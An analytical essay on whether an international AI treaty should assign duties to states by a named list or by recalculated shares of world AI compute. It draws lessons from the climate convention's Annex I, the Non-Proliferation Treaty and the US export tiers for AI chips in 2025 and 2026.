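# Fixed country lists and recalculated compute shares in AI treaties

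## Why an AI treaty would have to choose between naming states and measuring them

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems. Since 2023, researchers have drafted several international agreements that would use compute to decide which AI development needs oversight and which should stop. An agreement that placed heavier duties on the states with the most compute would need a way to identify those states. It could name states in its text, as the 1992 UN climate convention does in Annex I, or it could require compute to be measured at set intervals.

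### Why drafters count chips

Treaty proposals measure compute in two ways. For a single AI system, they count the floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic steps of arithmetic, used to train it. For a stock of chips, they measure speed, usually in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the speed of one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, puts that speed at 989 trillion operations a second. The draft limits each training run to 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about two years at full speed to perform that many. A state's compute is the combined speed of all its AI chips, and its compute share is that figure divided by the world total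 at the same date.

The case for using compute is largely practical. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, repeats the description of compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Unlike an algorithm, which anyone can copy, a chip can be in only one place at a time, and very few companies can make one. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the lithography machines. The paper also reports that Epoch AI, a research institute, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

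Compute is also a partial indicator of danger, because systems trained with more of it tend to be more capable, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws, and more capable systems can do more harm. Few actors hold large amounts of compute. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, finds that only a handful of actors in the United States, China and Europe have all the ingredients for frontier models (energy, compute, data, talent and capital). The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports that 75% of the most powerful supercomputers are in the Global North and less than 1% are in all of Africa.

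Compute is still a rough sign of capability, because scaling laws are only observed regularities and better algorithms weaken the link. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a developer could match a 10^24-operation system three years later with about 4 × 10^22 operations. Scher and colleagues would rather limit systems by capability, but nobody can yet predict it reliably before training. Adding up a country's chips gives an even rougher measure, because the total includes chips that only answer users' questions as well as chips that train new models. A large total is therefore stronger evidence of what a state could do with its chips than of what anyone there is doing.

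### The duties, and why they might be unequal

Reporting is probably the lightest duty that could depend on compute. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require each party to register the location of every cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, along with the type and number of chips, and to update the register at least every 90 days. Inspection is a heavier duty, because the host state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, by default up to 20 times a year. Parties would also have to fund the agency that runs the register and inspections, and stop anyone in their jurisdiction from training systems above a set size. Drafters can impose each of these duties equally or scale it to compute. For example, a large holder might report every quarter and a small one every year, or most of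 the budget might fall on the few states whose data centres need the most inspection.

Environmental lawyers call the principle behind such grading common but differentiated responsibilities. All states share the duty, but how much each must do depends on its contribution to the problem and its capacity to address it. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, applies this principle from the climate convention to AI and would fit obligations to a state's level of development, its technological capacity and the foundations of its governance. These criteria would still have to be turned into a list or a number before any government could know its obligations. There is also a political reason to grade them. By the World Internet Conference's account, 118 of the 193 UN member states took no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. Stauffacher doubts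 that most nations will accept binding rules that seem to stop them from catching up with the states that already have the technology, and he wants the same agreement to promise access to AI. Equal duties for states with almost no chips would make such an agreement harder for them to accept.

### Two devices and two errors

A fixed list is a group of states named in the legal text, and it changes only by amendment. A recalculated share is a measure of each state that is updated at set intervals and determines that state's duties. It can place a state in a tier (a group with the same duties) once the state passes a threshold, or it can set the size of a duty directly.

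Suppose that three states, A, B and C, hold all the world's AI chips. When they sign a treaty, they agree that any state with at least 10% of the world's compute should have heavy duties. At that point, only A and B meet the threshold. Some years later, C has ten times as much compute as before, while A and B have the same amount.

| State | H100-equivalents at signature | Share | H100-equivalents later | Share | Duties later under a fixed list | Duties later under a recalculated share |
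|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800,000 | 80% | 800,000 | 46.5% | Heavy | Heavy |
| B | 120,000 | 12% | 120,000 | 7.0% | Heavy | Light |
| C | 80,000 | 8% | 800,000 | 46.5% | Light | Heavy |

If the treaty named A and B, it now misclassifies two of its three parties, B and C. The more dangerous error is giving C light duties, because nearly half the world's compute is now where reporting and inspection are weakest. B is no longer a large holder but still has heavy duties. This matters less for risk, but it makes B much less willing to stay in the treaty, because B pays for inspectors while C, with almost seven times its compute, does not. A formula without tiers would have shifted the burden smoothly. If a $100 million budget were divided by compute share, A's bill would fall from $80 million to $46.5 million, B's would fall from $12 million to $7 million, and C's would rise from $8 million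 to $46.5 million.

The example also shows a weakness in using shares. B left the heavy tier only because C grew, not because B reduced its own compute. Had the parties set the threshold at 100,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10%, recalculation would have brought C in and kept B where it was. Scher and colleagues make a related point about chips that escape monitoring: the risk comes from their absolute number, not just their proportion of the world's stock. Even when C held only 8% of the total, its 80,000 H100-equivalents could in principle perform 10^24 operations in about three and a half hours, if all of them worked on one training run at full speed. Share is therefore a reasonable basis for dividing costs but a poor one for deciding who may train dangerous systems, since a ban on such training has to bind everyone, large or small.

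With a fixed list, the parties could correct either error only by amendment, and C has little reason to volunteer. Villalobos and Maas warn in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that a single detailed AI treaty might lock in the law for decades, because states have found multilateral treaties hard to amend. They prefer a framework convention, a broad agreement whose details states fill in through later protocols. This approach can also be slow. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement entered into force eleven and twenty-two years after the climate convention did, although the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took less than four months after its parent convention.

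Naming states has advantages. A parliament that ratifies a list knows what it is accepting, and the duties can start at once, before anyone has agreed on statistics. Negotiators can also include a state for reasons that no formula would capture. Measurement requires comparable figures from every state with a significant number of chips, and governments would have to sign without knowing which tier they will be in ten years later. Whether measurement is worth the trouble depends on how fast the ranking of states changes.

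### What the existing proposals sort

Most AI treaty proposals avoid this choice, at least in their central rule, because they classify AI systems rather than states. Scholefield and colleagues found that most of the proposals they reviewed regulate models above a certain amount of training compute. The thresholds range from 10^21 FLOP in Miotti and Wasil's *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* (2023) to 10^25 FLOP in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI. Scholefield and colleagues also recommend a threshold treaty, in which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models and developers and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

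Stauffacher proposes a binding core for systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold, to be set somewhere between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, and that also show capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. He bases this on bank regulation after 2008, when governments agreed on common standards for the banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system and left other banks to national rules. He makes a good argument that rivals could negotiate obligations more easily if they were attached to systems, because the same obligations would apply to American, Chinese and European models. But a treaty must also settle which states pay for the inspectors and which sit on the governing body, and his argument does not extend to those questions.

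The draft by Scher and colleagues combines both kinds of sorting. Its training limits are identical for every party. No one may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a new system or more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing one, and runs above 10^22 FLOP need advance approval. But the draft names states when it assigns power and funding. The Executive Council starts with the United States and China, each with a veto. The Council's members fund the regular budget, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each training run that needs approval.

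The draft makes training thresholds much easier to change than the Council's membership. If delay would be a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately for thirty days, after which the change needs the Council's approval. The Council can also add members, but the draft contains no figure at which a state would qualify. Scher and colleagues leave that to negotiation and the bargaining power of the states concerned. A state whose compute had grown tenfold would therefore have to negotiate for membership, or could stay outside the Council and pay nothing towards the regular budget.

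The version published by If Anyone Builds It has a different council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. Those five seats are also a fixed list, which diplomats drew up in 1945 for reasons unrelated to chips. The draft's budget rule is closer to a recalculated share, because all parties would contribute on a scale derived from the UN's scale for dividing its own costs, which is based mainly on national income. The 90-day registers would also give the agency much of the data it needs to calculate each party's compute, but in the draft they are meant for monitoring.

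None of these proposals sets a state's duties by its share of world compute. Neither do any of the enforcement policies that Koopmanschap and Barten catalogued from eight proposals, although seven of the eight include on-site inspectors and seven include a register of chip locations. The closest in name is the researcher Haydn Belfield's scheme for "compute-indexed domestic regulation", but its index applies to regulation inside each country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the scheme alongside his plans for an international AI agency and an agreement on secure chips.

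No treaty in force appears to assign duties by compute share either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* places international proposals for governing compute at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage". The first binding treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, opened for signature in September 2024. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and nothing in it depends on how many chips a party holds. Villalobos and Maas criticise it for exempting national security and defence and for mostly repeating states' existing duties.

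## How a fixed list works and ages: Annex I of the climate convention

Annex I of the 1992 UN climate convention shows how a list of states ages. In 1990, the states now on it produced about two-thirds of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. By 2023 they produced about a third, mostly because emissions elsewhere had grown. Over the same period the list gained eight names and lost one, but none of these changes brought in a large new emitter.

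### How negotiators chose the names

The United Nations (1992) text of the convention gives every party some duties, such as publishing an inventory of its emissions, and further duties to those listed in two annexes. Annex I originally named 35 states and the European Economic Community. Of these states, 24 were the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies. The other eleven were former communist countries in transition to a market economy, including Russia, Ukraine and Poland. Annex II named only the OECD members and the Community.

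Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, writes that states placed themselves in Annex I and Annex II, and that the result broadly matched OECD membership at the time. No income or emissions figure decided who went on either list. Turkey does not fit Rajamani's account well. It was listed in both annexes because it had belonged to the OECD since 1961, but its government objected that its economic circumstances justified neither listing.

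The lists also used the OECD's membership as it stood in 1992, so they left out Mexico and South Korea, which joined within the next four years. In 1997 the European Union argued that every OECD member should take on commitments. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* (2023), a history of these disputes, describes how both countries resisted. South Korea insisted that its legal status differed from Turkey's, and Mexico rejected any link between joining an organisation and having duties under the convention. If Annex I had referred to "members of the OECD" instead of naming them, both countries would have been added automatically when they joined, although they might then have hesitated to join.

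Some placements were odd from the start. In 1993 the lawyer Daniel Bodansky pointed out that Turkey, as an Annex II state, would have to help finance Saudi Arabia, which counted as a developing country. Saudi income per person was then about twice Turkey's. Israel, Singapore, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were also outside both annexes.

### What a place on the list required

An Annex I state had to adopt policies to limit its emissions, aiming to return them to their 1990 level. It had to report on those policies within six months after the convention took effect for that state. Other states had at least three years to file a first report, and the least developed countries could file when they chose.

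The countries in Annex II had to pay the full agreed costs of developing countries' reports and the agreed extra costs of those countries' climate measures. They also had to help the most vulnerable countries adapt, and to promote the transfer of technology. The former communist states did not have to pay any of this money, and the convention also gave them some leeway on emissions, including the choice of a base year other than 1990.

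These duties were mild, since states aimed for the 1990 level but had not promised to meet it. But the parties soon used the same list to assign stricter ones. In Berlin in 1995 they agreed to negotiate numerical limits for Annex I states and no new commitments for anyone else. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then required Annex I states to cut their combined emissions by 5% from 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. Individual targets, listed in the protocol's own Annex B, ranged from an 8% cut for the European Community to a 10% increase for Iceland.

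A government that accepted its place in Annex I in 1992 knew which other countries were on the list, but not what emissions limits the Kyoto Protocol would set for listed countries five years later. The protocol was a separate treaty, so a government could still refuse to join it, as the United States did.

### How a state gets on or off

The UNFCCC's *Proposals to amend the lists in annexes I and II*, a page by the convention's secretariat, explains the procedure, which comes from Articles 15 and 16:

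1. Any party can propose a change. The secretariat must send the text to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The Conference of the Parties (COP), which normally meets once a year, tries to reach consensus. If every effort fails, three-quarters of the parties present and voting can adopt the change.
3. The UN Secretary-General, who is the convention's depositary, formally notifies all parties.
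4. Six months after that notice, the change takes effect for every party that has not rejected it in writing.

A party that does not object at the last step is treated as having consented. This makes an annex easier to amend than the convention itself, where three-quarters of all parties must formally accept a change before it binds any of them.

Article 4.2(f) required a review of both lists by the end of 1998, but allowed changes only "with the approval of the Party concerned", so a majority could not use the review to add an unwilling state. Under Article 4.2(g), a willing state can notify the depositary that it intends to be bound by the Annex I duties on emissions, and nobody else has to agree.

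On paper, then, a change to the list should take little more than a year. The actual record is mixed:

| Change | COP decision | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia leaves Annex I; the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Croatia, Slovenia, Liechtenstein and Monaco enter | December 1997 | 13 August 1998 |
| Turkey leaves Annex II but stays in Annex I | November 2001, four years after the first formal proposal | 28 June 2002 |
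| Malta enters Annex I | December 2009 | 26 October 2010 |
| Cyprus enters Annex I | December 2011 | 9 January 2013 |
| Kazakhstan asks to enter Annex I | None; COP first considered the request in 1999 | Never |

The 1998 changes mostly updated Annex I to reflect changes in national borders. Czechoslovakia had dissolved at the end of 1992, more than a year before the convention entered into force, but it stayed on the list for over five years after its dissolution.

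Adding Malta and Cyprus was uncontroversial but still slow. For Cyprus, the parties agreed in December 2011, the United Nations sent the formal notice in July 2012, and the six-month wait ended in January 2013. Counting the six months' warning before the conference, the process took at least nineteen months for Cyprus and at least sixteen for Malta. When its addition took effect, each country had been in the European Union for more than five years.

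Turkey's request was much harder to settle. At the Kyoto conference in 1997, Azerbaijan and Pakistan proposed deleting Turkey from both annexes, arguing that it was only moderately developed and that its emissions were a fraction of the Annex I average. Iran and Kuwait agreed. The European Union and Australia wanted Turkey to accept duties under the new protocol first, and some states feared setting a precedent.

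The next three conferences did not settle the matter. In 2000 Turkey offered to stay in Annex I if it could leave Annex II, and a year later the parties accepted this and agreed to recognise Turkey's "special circumstances". Turkey joined the convention in 2004, twelve years after negotiators had listed it. It never had a Kyoto target, because it had not been a party when the others negotiated theirs. It was still asking to leave Annex I after 2015. For a treaty on AI compute, the years before 2004 are the most worrying part of this story, because they show that a state that disputes its place on a list can stay out of the treaty and so have no duties under it.

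Kazakhstan, by contrast, wanted to be on the list. When its 1999 request failed to win consensus, it used the shortcut in Article 4.2(g) in June 2000, and the UNFCCC began to treat it as an Annex I party for the purposes of the Kyoto Protocol. It asked for its original proposal to go back on the agenda in 2001, but the United Nations edition of the convention that lists Malta and Cyprus in Annex I does not list Kazakhstan.

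### Why moving was hard

In *The road less travelled*, Depledge (2009) studied Turkey, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which was already in Annex I but had no target in Annex B. She attributes their difficulties to burdensome procedures, contentious politics and worries about environmental integrity. The environmental concern was that a state whose economy had collapsed since 1990 could obtain a target well above its actual emissions and sell the difference to others as permits. Depledge still recommended making Annex B easier to amend, so that new states could take on targets.

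In a later comment on Müller's *Avoiding Firewall Fundamentalism*, an essay about the division between the two groups, she wrote that Annex I reflected the world's main economic and political divisions fairly well, and that the real problem was the enormous variety among the states outside it. But she advised against creating new lists of named countries, because they "inevitably introduce rigidity".

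Russia tried to make the list less rigid. In May 2011 it proposed adding one sentence to Article 4.2(f), under which the parties would review both lists periodically until the convention achieved its objective. The state concerned would still have had to approve any change. Russia said it would ask for a vote at that year's conference in Durban, but most parties preferred to continue discussions.

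Chee's *Deep divide over Russia's proposal to amend Convention* records the arguments made when discussions resumed in Doha in November 2012. The United States, which supported the idea, said that several of the ten largest economies and emitters were outside Annex I. China replied that the existing procedure worked, and gave Turkey's removal from Annex II as an example. Turkey answered that an efficient procedure would have removed it sooner. Saudi Arabia argued that two decades of economic change could not be compared with 150 years of historical responsibility, and Singapore said that the proposal went against the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities.

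The parties never adopted Russia's sentence, although it would not have forced any state to move. States that benefited from the list would not agree even to review it regularly.

### How badly the list has aged

The mismatch between Annex I and countries' current wealth and emissions is easiest to see among the rich states still outside the list. According to Climate Home News' *Switzerland and Canada propose ways to expand climate finance donors*, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, South Korea and Singapore all had national incomes above $40,000 per person in 2024, adjusted for local prices. Each had also emitted at least 250 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person since 1990, an average of more than seven tonnes a year. The convention gives all five the same formal status as Bolivia and Botswana.

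The list looks much less out of date, however, as a record of historical responsibility, which is how India and Saudi Arabia defended it in Doha. Rajamani cites figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, for carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019. Developed countries produced 57% of the total, three developing regions together produced 28%, and the least developed countries produced 0.4%.

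I would not expect this defence to transfer to AI.

Carbon dioxide emitted in 1900 is still warming the planet, but a chip scrapped five years ago can no longer train anything, so a list of the largest holders of compute could describe only the present. Compute also moves between states faster than emissions do.

The list had other merits. It was ready when the convention entered into force in March 1994, less than two years after its adoption. States have spent the three decades since then discussing criteria for each country's fair contribution and, as Rajamani notes, have agreed on very little. The list also protected poor countries from limits that could have slowed their development, and it confined disputes over membership to a few countries. If a formula had reopened every state's status each year, formal talks as long as Turkey's, which lasted four years, might have been typical.

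But the same protection covered Singapore and Qatar, and the listed states increasingly resented it. In 1997 the US Senate unanimously opposed any agreement that set new limits for Annex I states without also setting some for developing countries in the same period. Canada, Japan and Russia, which were bound by the first round of Kyoto targets, later refused to take part in a second. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* attributes their refusal to the absence of the United States and to the growing share of emissions from countries such as Brazil, China and India, which the outdated list still exempted from targets.

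### How the Paris Agreement did without a list

Before the 2015 Paris conference, the American climate envoy Todd Stern suggested that annexes might be acceptable if countries joined Annex I automatically when they rose above set thresholds. Müller doubted that such an annex could win consensus. China, Singapore and Qatar negotiate with the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, which matters to them for many reasons besides climate. Joining an annex of developed states would in effect have meant leaving that bloc. Müller's objection applies to any threshold that also labels the countries that cross it, even if the data behind it are good.

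The Paris Agreement has no annex. It still refers to developed and developing countries and says developed countries should take the lead, but it defines neither group, so states can decide for themselves which one they belong to. Each state also sets its own emissions target and updates it over time.

Since the parties could hardly change the list, they made exceptions to it. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* traces the later idea of individual treatment back to such exceptions, including Turkey's "special circumstances". Another exception was for Iceland, where a single new factory could noticeably raise national emissions. After three years of talks, the parties let very small economies exclude from their Kyoto totals up to 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from such projects. Only Iceland and Monaco signed up.

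Self-chosen duties are harder to enforce. Anyone could check whether Canada had met its Kyoto target, but whether a state's Paris target is adequate is a political question. An AI treaty might accept this weakness for voluntary funding, but letting states choose their own inspections would work poorly, because a state with something to hide could offer very few.

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static" and depends on its current circumstances. The Court also described states between the two categories, which have developed considerably since 1992 and now emit a lot. Judge Xue complained that the Court had given no credible criteria for identifying these states. Rajamani agrees, but adds that the climate treaties have no such criteria for any of their categories.

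### The 2024 proposals to choose contributors by formula

The old division survived most clearly in climate finance, which the Paris Agreement still requires developed countries to provide. In 2024, during negotiations on a new finance goal, Switzerland and Canada became the first to propose exact criteria for adding contributors. Canada argued that a "static understanding" of who should pay limited the money available. The table lists each test and some of the states that would have met it, according to Climate Home News. Income means gross national income per person, adjusted for local prices.

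| Proposal | Emissions test | Income test | States affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, first test | Among the ten largest current emitters | Above $22,000 | Saudi Arabia, Russia and possibly China |
| Switzerland, second test | At least 250 tonnes per person, past and current | Above $40,000 | Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Czechia and Poland |
| Canada, first test | Among the ten largest cumulative emitters | $20,000 | China |
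| Canada, second test | None | Above $52,000 | Saudi Arabia and South Korea, depending on how income is measured |

India, Indonesia, Brazil and Iran have large total emissions but fell below the Swiss income threshold. Russia, Czechia and Poland were already in Annex I, but as former communist states they had never been in Annex II.

The Swiss text did not specify a price base for its $22,000 test. China passed the test in current international dollars and failed it in constant 2021 dollars, so that choice alone decided whether the world's largest emitter would have to contribute. The text also gave no starting year for past emissions, so Climate Home News had to assume 1990. Any formula for compute would need similar choices, and states near a threshold would fight over each of them.

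The Swiss negotiator Felix Wertli liked that "everybody can check where they stand", and that countries could move out as well as in. An earlier Swiss paper had listed other possible indicators, including foreign investment and having a space programme, and had raised the option of updating a threshold every two years. The United States was also open to criteria, but according to Rediff's *Climate Finance Goal*, it did not want many new contributors in any event. Negotiators would therefore probably have checked which states the thresholds covered before choosing them.

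None of this made it into the final text of the COP29 conference in Baku that November (UNFCCC, 2024). The text set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead", and contained no formula for new contributors. Pettinotti, in *Why attempts at expanding the climate donor base fell flat at COP29*, explains that developing countries' contributions remained voluntary, that they had no duty to report them, and that contributing would not affect their status. Even so, none formally agreed to contribute to the goal. But China seems to have objected more to being obliged to pay than to paying, since it announced at the same conference that it had provided $24.5 billion in climate finance since 2016 and was willing to continue voluntarily.

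### A list closed on purpose

The parties to the climate convention can at least amend Annex I. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty classifies states by a past date, defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The definition names no states, but only five met it: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia later took), the United Kingdom, France and China. India tested a device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, but none of them can qualify unless the parties amend the treaty, and any of the five can block an amendment.

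The drafters had good reason to close the list of nuclear-weapon states. Recognition is a privilege, and an open threshold would have offered it to any government that built and tested a bomb. Annex I imposes burdens, so closing that list favours states that grow while outside it. An AI treaty that gave the largest holders of compute a veto, or a right to train systems forbidden to others, would have a similar reason to close its list, because recalculating membership would encourage states to buy more chips to qualify.

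Not every nuclear-armed state joined the nuclear treaty after its list was closed. India, Pakistan and Israel never have, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

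## Country tiers for AI chips: the United States export lists of 2025 and 2026

The US export-control system is the closest real case of sorting countries into tiers for AI chips. The United States sets the rules alone, without the agreement of the countries in the tiers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes them, and it sorts countries by trust and alliance as well as by compute. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so they matter far beyond the United States. Between January 2025 and November 2026, BIS introduced a set of tiers, abandoned it, moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) up and imposed new licence requirements on five other countries.

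### The three tiers of January 2025

BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The regulatory text, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a page in a database of AI laws, divided the world as follows:

| Tier | Members | Treatment of large chip orders |
|---|---|---|
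| Top | The United States and 18 named allies and partners | No cap, and no licence for buyers based in the tier once they had signed a certificate |
| Middle | Every country in neither of the other tiers, about 120 in all | Licences normally approved up to a cap for each country, then refused |
| Bottom | Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Licences normally refused |

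The 18 partners included Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. The White House's fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described them as places that protect technology well and whose technology industries fit American interests. It gave no compute threshold for qualifying. Poland and Portugal were in the middle tier, although both belong to NATO and the European Union, as does Belgium, which was one of the 18. For the bottom tier, BIS reused its list of countries under an American arms embargo. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that list also includes Haiti and the Central African Republic.

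The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, using 16-bit operations, that is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Dividing the rule's limits by that figure gives almost exactly the round numbers of chips in the White House fact sheet:

| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents |
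|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same, if its government gave assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| Approved national company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved national company in one country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

The country cap was a running total for all three years, and chips exported before 2025 did not count towards it. To double its cap, a government had to bring its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security into line with those of the United States. BIS planned to publish each country's running total. It would review the caps every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave no figures for the years after 2027,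 because security needs and the industry were changing.

BIS's tally would have undercounted a country's compute because it excluded small orders and chips bought by companies that BIS had approved as "validated end users", which had their own limits. By 2027, two approved national companies in a middle-tier country could have held a total of 640,000 H100-equivalents, while other buyers there held 50,000 under the country's cap. The tally would then have omitted more than 90% of the country's chips. An exporting government that had already vetted the two companies might accept that omission, but a treaty that used such a tally to assign duties would badly misclassify the country.

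### How the rule combined a list with a share

The tiers were a fixed list. Only a new rule could change the names in the top tier, and a middle-tier country stayed where it was however much its compute grew or shrank. For large companies based in the top tier, however, the rule used shares that had to be worked out again as the companies grew. A company that met the security standards could become a "universal" validated end user and build data centres in most of the world without a licence for each shipment. In return, it had to accept these limits:

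- It could place no more than 25% of its AI compute outside the top tier.
- It could place no more than 7% in any single country outside the top tier.
- If it was American, it could place no more than 50% outside the United States.

It also had to report to BIS every 1 February and 1 August on its chips, facility by facility.

If an American company owned chips equivalent to one million H100s, it could put up to 70,000 of them in Brazil, a middle-tier country, and up to 250,000 across the middle tier. To use that full allowance, it would have to spread them over at least four countries. If the company doubled in size, its limit in Brazil would rise to 140,000 without any decision by BIS. Brazil's own cap would stay at 50,000 through 2027, however fast the industry grew.

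The recalculated share also had a weakness, because it could rise in a country where nothing had changed. If the company had 70,000 H100-equivalents in Brazil and scrapped 200,000 old ones in Texas, Brazil's share of its compute would rise from 7% to 8.75%. The rule forbade companies to "transfer or install" more than 7% in one country, which left it unclear whether they would have to remove chips already there.

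These were also shares of each company's compute, not the world's. Ten companies could each have put 7% of their chips in the same country, which would then have held 7% of their combined compute. Nobody would have had to calculate that country's total, even though the companies' reports would have contained much of the data.

The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced AI models, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. It exempted any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best model whose weights were already public. As public models improved, this threshold would have risen without a new rule, but a developer still had to estimate it from benchmark results or ask BIS to do so.

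### Withdrawal two days before the deadline

Most of the rule's requirements would have applied from 15 May 2025, the compliance date given in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). On 13 May, BIS, by then under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. The notice and the replacement took another eighteen months. In the meantime, the three tiers remained in the published regulations, but exporters could ignore them.

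The most developed attempt to regulate AI chips by a recalculated share produced almost no evidence about whether the method works. BIS abandoned the rule before the August 2025 reports were due, so nobody learned whether companies would count their chips consistently or how BIS would check the counts.

BIS continued to enforce an older list. In October 2023 it had extended its chip licence requirements to three existing country groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) puts the number of countries covered by this extension at 43. The UAE was one of them because it belonged to D:4, which BIS uses to control missile technology.

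### The UAE moves up

On 10 July 2026, BIS took the UAE out of D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4, and put it in A:5, a group of countries that can receive many sensitive goods without a licence. The change took effect the same day. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* contains the rule and shows that the new status was narrower than it sounds. BIS still required a licence for advanced AI chips sent to the UAE unless the recipient and every end user were on a list of approved entities:

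- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Core42, its cloud business
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

G42 and Core42 have only temporary approval, which lapses on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. That date appears in both the rule's explanatory text and the note to the list, though some accounts give 10 April. If the two companies have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply for approval like anyone else. The Secretary of Commerce must decide on any request within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser.

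The reasons for the upgrade were mostly military and diplomatic. BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for the American military operation Epic Fury, and its commitment to keeping sensitive technology from being diverted. The release also mentioned a May 2025 agreement on AI, in which the UAE promised to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American data centres. Neither document gave a figure for how much compute the UAE had.

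The upgrade also shows that a country's tier may reveal little about what happens inside it. After July, Microsoft's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi could import AI chips without a licence, but an unapproved Emirati company still needed one, because access to chips depended on the list of approved companies.

### Five countries move down

BIS published the replacement for the Diffusion rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It formally rescinded the three tiers, which had "never been enforced", according to the rule's text as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It also required licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Katten explains that recipients based in the United States are exempt from this licence requirement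 but must report every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule requires licences for the UAE, with an exception for approved entities.

BIS chose the five countries because it thought chips sent there were more likely than normal to be diverted to Chinese or other restricted users. It will consider licence applications case by case. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the criteria are how effective each country's export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement. The number of chips a country has therefore does not by itself determine whether it is on the list.

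All five had been in the middle tier of the Diffusion rule. Formally, exporters to Malaysia faced a cap from January 2025. From May 2025 BIS enforced neither the cap nor a general licence requirement for Malaysia, and in November 2026 the country became subject to a licence requirement without the old cap. A company that planned a large data centre there in summer 2025 would have seen the rules change before it finished building.

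Under the new rule, suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 750 H100s, to companies based in China or another restricted country. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, if their operator later starts renting them to such companies. Older controls depended on where a chip was going and where the buyer had its headquarters, so a Chinese company could rent the same chips in Malaysia. The new rule attributes compute to its users, which any treaty would also have to consider when assigning data centres to states.

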